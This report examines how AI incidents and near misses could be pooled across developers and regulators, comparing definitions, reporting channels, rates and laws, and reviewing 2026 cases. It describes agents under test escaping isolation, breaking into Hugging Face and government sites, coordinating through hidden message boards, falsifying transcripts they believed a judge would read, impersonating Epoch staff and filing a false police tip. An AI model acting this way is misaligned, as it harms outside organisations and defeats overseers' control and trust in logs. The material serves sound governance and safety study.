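# Pooling incident and near-miss evidence across AI developers and regulators

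## What are AI incidents and near misses, and what does it mean to pool them?

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a boundary that someone set for it. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't. If a hospital's software wrongly clears a sick patient to go home and the patient dies, that is an incident. If a nurse notices the mistake before the patient leaves, it is a near miss, even though the software fault is the same.

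The company that ran the system holds most of the useful evidence about such events, including logs, transcripts and records of which safeguards worked. Pooling means combining reports from several organisations so that people can analyse them together. A failure too rare for one company to recognise as a pattern may be obvious in reports from five. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, observe that mature high-risk fields include near-miss surveillance in their routine detection work, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

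AI has a handful of public incident collections, which draw largely on the news. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers events from reputable media outlets and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. This method works tolerably for a chatbot scandal but badly when an agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools instead of only producing text) gets around its limits during a private test and harms nobody, because journalists are unlikely to hear of it.

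### Harm, near harm and broken limits

Anyone who wants to pool reports has to tell contributors what to send, and the existing definitions give different answers.

The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health; the running of critical infrastructure; human rights or rights protected by labour and intellectual property law; or property, communities or the environment. An event that only "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, a category that explicitly includes near misses. The paper also defines two more severe categories than the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death or damage of similar weight, and a disaster may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope.

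The OECD's definition of an incident is otherwise broad. It includes deliberate misuse, psychological harm, a company's financial losses, and harm that occurs before deployment, such as copyright infringement in training. The hazard category is broader still, since it covers standing risks as well as events. This makes hazards awkward to pool, because an analyst can count the times an agent nearly deleted a database, but it is hard to see how to count a "circumstance" that has lasted two years.

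The AI Incident Database, a public repository run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated (quoted in Sidhu and colleagues). A near miss that the OECD would classify as a hazard therefore counts as an incident in the database. Because the event need only be alleged, the editors can include a case without first establishing that it happened as described.

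In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, took a different starting point in voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.) It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only measures that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or to maintain human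 oversight.

That definition does not mention harm. The agencies say the actions may or may not affect an outside party and may occur in development, evaluation or use. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

The two vocabularies therefore draw the line between incident and near miss differently. The OECD defines a near miss as an event in which nobody was harmed, while the American agencies define it as one in which the operator's limits held. An agent that breaks out of its test environment but does no damage is a hazard under the OECD's definition and a control incident under the agencies'. Conversely, a medical chatbot that injures a user by giving dangerous advice has caused an incident under the OECD's definition, but it may not have evaded any control.

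Legislators differ in a similar way. Sidhu and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act defines incidents mainly by actual harm, while California's SB 53 also includes one kind of event that need not have harmed anyone.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization", meaning how far an event must have progressed towards harm before it qualifies, among seven choices that the designers of any reporting system have to make. Harm is often easier to verify than danger, and requiring it keeps the number of reports down. But a collection that requires harm provides little evidence about events that a safeguard or luck stopped before they caused any. This looks like a severe drawback for agents under test, because those events may be most of the evidence there is.

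### Target and source

The agencies also had to distinguish control incidents from the cybersecurity incidents that federal bodies have handled for years. Under the existing federal definition, a cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA describe the system or its information as the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident.

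One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If an agent breaks into another company's server without instruction, the agent is the source of the first and the server is the target of the second. But control incidents don't have to involve a computer intrusion. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery without authority, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions.

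"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats the text as a command. It also excludes models that someone has intentionally backdoored, meaning built or altered in advance to misbehave when triggered. In both cases, the agencies regard the agent as having followed instructions from the wrong person. The National Law Review summarizes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

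The agencies do not argue for the exclusion at length, but there is a decent case for it. The response to an attack is better defences against attackers, while an agent that exceeds its task unprompted is a reason to re-examine how its developer trained and contained it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* similarly argues that different causes may need different investigations even when the results look alike. A pool that mixed hijacked agents with self-directed ones would also be a poor guide to how often agents overstep by themselves.

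In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion a blind spot. He is concerned about the attacked organisation, which suffers an intrusion whoever gave the order. This seems a weak objection to the category, since a hijacked agent's break-in still qualifies as a cybersecurity incident and the victim can report it as one. But it points to a real difficulty with evidence, because the victim sees what the agent did to its systems, while the developer or operator holds the record of what the agent had read beforehand. Often neither can classify the event alone, so a sensible pool would need a place for events whose cause nobody has yet established.

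Under the guidance, injected instructions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. This leaves open how to classify mixed cases, in which an attacker starts an event and the agent then goes well beyond what the attacker asked for.

Federal usage of the term has changed quickly and may change again. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, proposed two categories: attacks on AI, such as prompt injection, and incidents in which the use or malfunction of AI causes harm. The October definition is narrower in that it excludes misuse and ordinary error, but broader in that it doesn't require harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST is now considering a revision of its main incident-response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. Participants in the same workshop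 discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### One event under four definitions

In an invented case, a developer tests an agent on a security exercise inside what is meant to be a closed network. Nobody has told the agent to touch anything outside the network, but it finds a way out and tries to log in to a real company's website. The login fails, the agent returns to its exercise, and nobody loses anything.

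| Definition | What decides the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, in Perset and Aranda | Whether harm followed | Not an incident; a hazard if harm could plausibly have followed |
| AI Incident Database, in Sidhu and colleagues | Whether someone alleges harm or near harm | An incident if the editors accept a refused login as near harm |
| Control incident, in NIST, NSA and CISA | Whether a significant uninstructed action compromised the operator's limits | A control incident, provided the action was significant |
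| Existing federal cybersecurity definition, in NIST, NSA and CISA | Whether the event endangered a system or violated security policy | Probably an incident, since the agent went where policy barred it |

Small changes in the facts would change how the event is classified. If the developer's own gateway had stopped the attempt before it left the network, the limits would have held and the event would probably be a control near-miss. If the agent had acted on a command that an attacker had hidden in the exercise files, the event would no longer fall in the control category. If the login had succeeded and customer records had leaked, all four definitions would apply.

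People who agree on the facts can still disagree in good faith about what counts as "significant". One developer might log a single refused login as a control incident, while another might not. The agencies list a severity scale among their areas for future work.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Once a developer has decided what the event was, it has to decide whom to tell. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include several of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Forum argues that people confuse three separate activities, which its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) compares along four dimensions.

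| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, with no triggering event | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
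| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

In the invented case, response means the developer's staff shutting the agent down, preserving the logs and calling the website's owner. Reporting means formally notifying a public authority, if the event meets the authority's threshold. Sharing might mean discussing with other developers, a month later, how the agent got out and what would have caught it sooner.

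The Frontier Model Forum holds that near misses and other precursor events should generally be shared voluntarily. It argues that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with reports of little value, and that vague ones would lead companies to report inconsistently. It adds that companies will share less in a sharing forum if taking part exposes them to reporting obligations. These worries are reasonable, but the Frontier Model Forum's own members would be subject to the reporting duties. Also, if near misses are shared only voluntarily, regulators will see only the ones that companies choose to show them.

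Pooling uses the material that arrives through these three channels and is not itself a fourth. It depends on all three, including response, because nobody can learn later from logs that were not preserved in the first hours.

### Counts and exposure

A pile of reports yields a count, and a count on its own says little about risk. Exposure is the number of opportunities that an event had to occur, such as test runs or hours of agent activity. Dividing events by exposure gives a rate:

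rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Suppose one developer reports 12 control incidents in 6,000 test runs and another reports 3 in 100. The first has four times as many incidents, but the second developer's agents overstepped fifteen times as often, in 3% of runs compared with 0.2%. Adding the two together gives 15 incidents in 6,100 runs, or about 0.25%, which is close to the first developer's rate and hides the second's problem.

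An incident rate also depends on the conditions of the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Eurasia Review warns against reading that as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. A pool that recorded the 8% without those conditions would mislead its users.

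The numerator is no easier to count. Those 10 runs contained 19 separate actions, and the institute disclosed them as one episode, so a database could defensibly record 1, 10 or 19 incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many among the field's open problems.

Common forms help with part of this. Perset and colleagues narrowed 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks to 29 for an OECD reporting form, seven of them mandatory. Eurasia Review proposes a shorter record for events involving agents: the assignment and tools, what the agent did beyond them, the evidence, how staff detected and contained it, the effect on others, and the conditions for restarting. That would make single cases much easier to compare. But the list has no entry for runs in which nothing went wrong, and these don't fit naturally in a form that describes one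 event. Developers would have to report exposure (how many runs there were) separately, and that number could show rivals how much testing a company does.

Some organizations may be unwilling to share reports, because a candid one may also be useful to a competitor, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. The reports they do share are unlikely to be a fair sample of what happened, so it is unclear how much they show. Readers of the same reports may also disagree. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. Disagreement over how much danger an incident reveals is harder to accommodate, because a regulator or a developer may have to act on one answer.

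## What did the incidents of 2026 show about how evidence travels?

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into, probed or sent false information to outsiders' computer systems. Most of the agents were in training or under test, and the systems' owners had usually not agreed to take part. The dates when each party learned of these events are a fairly good test of whether pooling could work in practice, because no one can share a report of an incident until someone notices it.

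### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents reached the internet on 8 July, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

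Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems set off an investigation, which at first had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. A day later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. For several days each company had held only part of the evidence. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

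The first evidence inside OpenAI appeared two months earlier. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task that needed files from the internet, which it was not permitted to access. It tried to get them by breaking through an internal software server, but failed. By 26 May, 46 days before the breach, other agents had succeeded, helped by notes that agents were leaving for one another on the same server. At about that time an internal team noticed both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

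On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the following day, and they then exploited a different flaw.

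OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The people who led its incident response did not know at the time about the agents' message board or what it signified. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also focuses on the report's timeline. The evidence did not reach the right people within OpenAI, let alone other developers.

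OpenAI quickly reported the flaw that the agents had used, telling the server software's vendor on 6 July, a day after responders confirmed the compromise. Security teams have disclosed flaws this way for decades. There was no equally settled practice for sharing the other half of the finding, that agents under test were looking for ways out and helping each other find them. OpenAI first described the message board in public on 5 August, at a security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

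### Events that took months to surface

On 18 June an OpenAI model that was learning to do medical research online got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the portal holds no individual medical records, and that OpenAI told the agency Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. Mint doesn't say when OpenAI itself discovered the incident, so it is unclear how much of the delay came after OpenAI knew.

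On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police spam filter caught the tip. On 28 September Anthropic discovered what had happened, and it told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

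The police called this "two-month delay" unacceptable. It actually lasted 81 days, but Anthropic was unaware of the tip for the first 72. A deadline that ran from discovery could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

A developer can also miss incidents when it searches its own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the cases by reviewing transcripts, and the Anadolu Agency's July report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dated the faulty tests back to April. In September the company disclosed a fourth case, which had happened in January and which the earlier scan had missed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. A developer that reports everything it finds may therefore still report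 too few events, so a pool should probably record how the developer searched as well as what it found.

Some cases became known only because outsiders looked for them. On 4 September four researchers published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes about 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used the wiki to trade answers to a timed web-search task. Its administrator took them for spammers. Inc. Russia reports that he deleted an average of 100 pages a day over five days while the agents created about 400 new ones.

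The agents' activity collapsed on 22 June. The researchers believe OpenAI's staff had found the wiki the day before, partly because visitors who behaved like humans had arrived from OpenAI's network addresses. If they are right, people at the company knew for more than ten weeks and told nobody outside. But this is an inference from one side of the record, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that the agents were its own.

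In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used public web archives and a web-security service's public records to find failed and rather crude hacking attempts against a data service of the US Department of Education and against Library and Archives Canada. Several of the researchers belong to Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Antena 3's *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* gives the dates and reports more than 200,000 requests to the American site and 899 to the Canadian one, 13 of which tested it for weaknesses.

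Transluce could not say with certainty whose agents these were. The Canadian attempts resembled activity that it had earlier attributed to OpenAI. The American ones matched a search task in a benchmark that Google had published, which is a clue, but someone other than Google could have been running the benchmark. If a pool required a developer's name for each event, anyone filing these would have to guess.

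Evidence travelled fastest in the latest case. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, was testing how agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon behave when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the relevant benchmark. Epoch noticed at once and opened a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory found the activity in its transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The fullest account of the incident is TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

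Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that nobody accessed private data. Epoch relied on Trajectory's account of which model was involved and did not verify it. Accounts also differ on the number of agents. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* gives 80, which may be a total over several rounds of the test.

### The delays side by side

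The numbers in brackets are days from the start of the event. A dash means that the accounts named above give no date.

| Case | Event | Who noticed, and when | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July (5); OpenAI, 19 July (8) | 20 July (9) | – | Hugging Face, 16 July (5); OpenAI, 21 July (10) |
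| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | – | 10 September (84) | Same notice | September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | – | – | 30 July (91–120) |
| Further break-in (Anthropic) | January | Anthropic, by September | – | – | September (over 7 months) |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | Same notice; White House, – | October (at least 83) |
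| German wiki (agents naming OpenAI) | From 11 May | Administrator, as spam; outside researchers later | – | – | 4 September (116) |
| US Department of Education (unconfirmed) | 17 June | Outside researchers, by September | September (76–105) | Same notice | 30 September (105) |
| Library and Archives Canada (unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | Outside researchers, by September | About 4 months | Same notice | 30 September (125) |
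| Epoch AI (Trajectory Labs, Gemini) | 20 October | Epoch AI, same day (0) | 21 October (1) | – | By 16 November (27) |

The last date comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which says BleepingComputer reported the case on 16 November from material both organisations had published. For several of the events, it is doubtful whether the law required any of these notices.

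Only two of the organisations on the receiving end recognised an attack for what it was within days, and both work in AI. The wiki's administrator and the police spam filter treated the agents as junk traffic, and the Department of Education told Transluce it had seen no effect on its services. A reporting system that relied on victims to come forward would therefore have collected little beyond the Hugging Face and Epoch cases.

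Even a capable victim can struggle to establish what happened in an attack. The Record reported that Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. The company also had to revise its account as evidence came in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and on 30 July corrected what it had said about third parties' role. A database entry copied from the 16 July notice and never updated would have lacked detail and been partly wrong.

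None of these accounts credits a journalist with finding a case first. Reporters covered the cases after developers, victims and researchers had found them, so incident collections that draw on the news would have received them later still. One other case came from a government evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute, whose July tests involved a Claude model.

### What the investigators could examine

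Two sets of investigators published reports on the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. OpenAI's own report is 37 pages long, and the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its findings. In an update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had engaged CrowdStrike as an adviser "since the early days of the incident response". METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, wrote the other report, which is 91 pages long.

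Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning. From these they worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000, to go through the material.

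That is far more than outsiders usually see, and it improved the findings. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but on the third visit the investigators learned that a label they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of one agent, which had organised much of the work. They also received a fuller set of transcripts after complaining about gaps in an earlier one.

OpenAI set the period for the investigation, but accounts of the dates differ. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the same period in a summary of the work. According to a footnote in the full report, OpenAI defined the scope as 26 June to 13 July. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, since virtually all the transcripts that the investigators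 reviewed were from 7 July or later.

The larger omissions concerned the beginning and end of the events. The scope excluded what happened in May, when agents first reached the internet and someone at OpenAI noticed. It also excluded OpenAI's investigation process, its plans for preventing a repeat, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, even though that compromise set off the alert of 19 July. Platformer complains that OpenAI's account of the compromise is minimal, although agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's report does have a short section on it, which covers what the agents obtained but is much less detailed than the account of Hugging Face.

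As a result, the outside investigators could say a good deal about what the agents did and why, but almost nothing about why the company had not stopped them. Other developers would most want an answer to the second question, because they have alerts and on-call staff too. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than a hundred. They state that, except where their text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.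 Any investigator who depends on developers for future invitations has the same problem, and admitting it is helpful but doesn't remove it.

OpenAI's report and the METR and Redwood work should not be pooled as independent confirmation of each other, because both relied on OpenAI's logs and OpenAI drew partly on the METR and Redwood work in writing its report. The METR and Redwood investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so their work does not verify it. Hugging Face's records are the closest to an independent source.

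The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They wrongly believed that an automated judge would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made some of their actions look like different ones. All the examples were small. But asking a developer to attach its logs to a form relies on the logs being accurate, which is no longer safe to assume with capable agents.

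The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a fuller inquiry, as METR has since described it, would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. This could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a place for narrower early investigations that establish basic facts. Both kinds would suit a pool quite well, with a short factual notice filed soon after the event and an analysis of causes replacing it later.

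### Would an earlier report have helped?

The obvious argument for pooling is that several organisations seem to have had the same failure, in which a test that was supposed to be isolated had a route to the internet. It happened to OpenAI, Anthropic and Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs moved its test to a local copy of Epoch's website after the first episode, but on 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and got back to the real site.

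But the causes differed. Anthropic's models reached the internet without breaking any barrier, because a third party's test environment had exposed them to it by mistake in all three cases, according to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026). OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and in the UK institute's case the internet access was deliberate. A warning to check the network settings would have helped Anthropic a lot but probably not OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at the same level on its scale for loss of control. That may be reasonable as a measure of severity, but a pool that recorded only the level would leave out the causes, which engineers need to know.

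A less obvious common factor is that agents often misbehaved when they couldn't complete a task. OpenAI's agents first tried to get out in May because a training task needed files they could not reach. In July, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible exercise by accident. Transluce's researchers saw agents turn to more aggressive methods when ordinary requests for data failed. Trajectory set an impossible task on purpose and got much the same result. MINT Research reports that Anthropic flagged over 10% of its production training environments for problems that included broken tasks.

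This looks like the kind of pattern pooling should reveal, since a company that finds one broken task tends to fix it and move on. The evidence is only suggestive for now, because these accounts don't show how many impossible tasks ended with an agent quietly giving up.

If OpenAI had told other developers in late May what its internal team had seen, Anthropic might have searched its transcripts in June instead of July and closed the faulty environment sooner. That could have prevented any break-in that came after the warning, but not those of January or April. If the outside supplier of the environment had other customers, a report that named the supplier could have protected them too, with very little effort. The name would have to be right, and Hugging Face's correction shows that it might not be.

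The breach of Hugging Face is weaker evidence for pooling than it first appears. OpenAI already had the warnings, and other companies could hardly have acted on them. A message to Hugging Face itself had the best chance of preventing the breach. OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users on 13 and 26 May, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May episode to the July attack. If someone had noticed the use of these credentials and told Hugging Face, it could have searched for others that were exposed. An agent found one batch on 10 July in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. But it isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI knew about the May credentials before the investigation.

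A warning about leaky test environments would not have helped the Medicare portal or the Philadelphia police, because in both cases the developer had put the agent on the web intentionally. A report that agents doing ordinary research had begun to attack websites might have helped. Mint lists such attempts against a university library and an education data site between 25 and 28 May, three weeks before the Medicare case. But there is no sign that anyone recognised them at the time, and Transluce pieced them together months later.

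In 2026, sharing clearly helped people find events that had already happened. Hugging Face's announcement meant that OpenAI could compare its own evidence with it. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers who found the German wiki began searching because OpenAI had admitted that its agents reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed its three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing doesn't prove that one led to the other, but it would be a surprising coincidence if they were unrelated.

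The Trajectory tests most clearly suggest that publishing evidence is not enough. By 20 October, the OpenAI and METR reports had been public for eight weeks. They described agents that were given impossible tasks, attacked outside websites and left each other messages in a shared software store. Trajectory then gave agents an impossible task and access to the website of a real organisation, Epoch, and its agents also set up a message board in a shared software store. Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory admitted it should have obtained Epoch's consent beforehand and taken further precautions. Epoch then agreed to more tests with internet access from 26 October, and agents sent over 65,000 further requests to its systems. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November and now recommends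 strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Google has the results, but Punto Informatico could not establish whether it had changed its safeguards.

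## What must developers report by law, and which events escape?

The companies behind these cases mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. California and the European Union already had laws requiring developers to report AI incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. But these laws mostly require reports only for incidents involving death, injury or large-scale damage, and the agents' break-ins caused little of that. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' threshold.

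### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, which an archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
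2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. So when nobody has been hurt, a developer must report only if property damage exceeds $1 billion or the deception clause applies, and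 that clause also refers to catastrophic risk.

Under the enacted text, the developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. In a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the 15 days run from the incident itself, which would have made a large difference in the Philadelphia case, where discovery took 72 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

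The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include logs, the safeguards that worked, or the number of runs in which nothing happened. The developer may amend it. Members of the public can file reports through the same portal, which Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center hosts. Officials must review developers' reports but don't have to review those from the public.

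The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Every frontier developer must report, but oddly the penalty applies only to large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million.

Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials might learn from these summaries about an event that did not qualify as an incident, but the law doesn't require developers to list events in them.

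New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version referred to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, that companies will have 72 hours to report, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules. IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, says that the contents of the report match California's, that the attorney general enforces the law, and that private parties cannot sue under it. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

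The laws also differ in when the duty to report begins. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that New York's original act, signed in December 2025, would require companies to report an incident if they reasonably believed one had occurred, while California's duty applied only when one definitely had. New York's rule seems better, because under California's a company can put off reporting until its own inquiry is complete. OpenAI did roughly this in Australia. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited a month after discovering the breach of the Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

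Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition, so developers will have another recipient for their reports but will probably report few additional incidents.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities.

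Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

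The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than California's. It also doesn't require dozens of casualties, but it has no equivalent of the deception clause. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. These providers must therefore guard against loss of control, but they have to report it only if one of the four harms follows.

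Under Article 73, the deadline is two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Article 55 sets no number of days, but signatories to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to the same three deadlines, plus one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The periods run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

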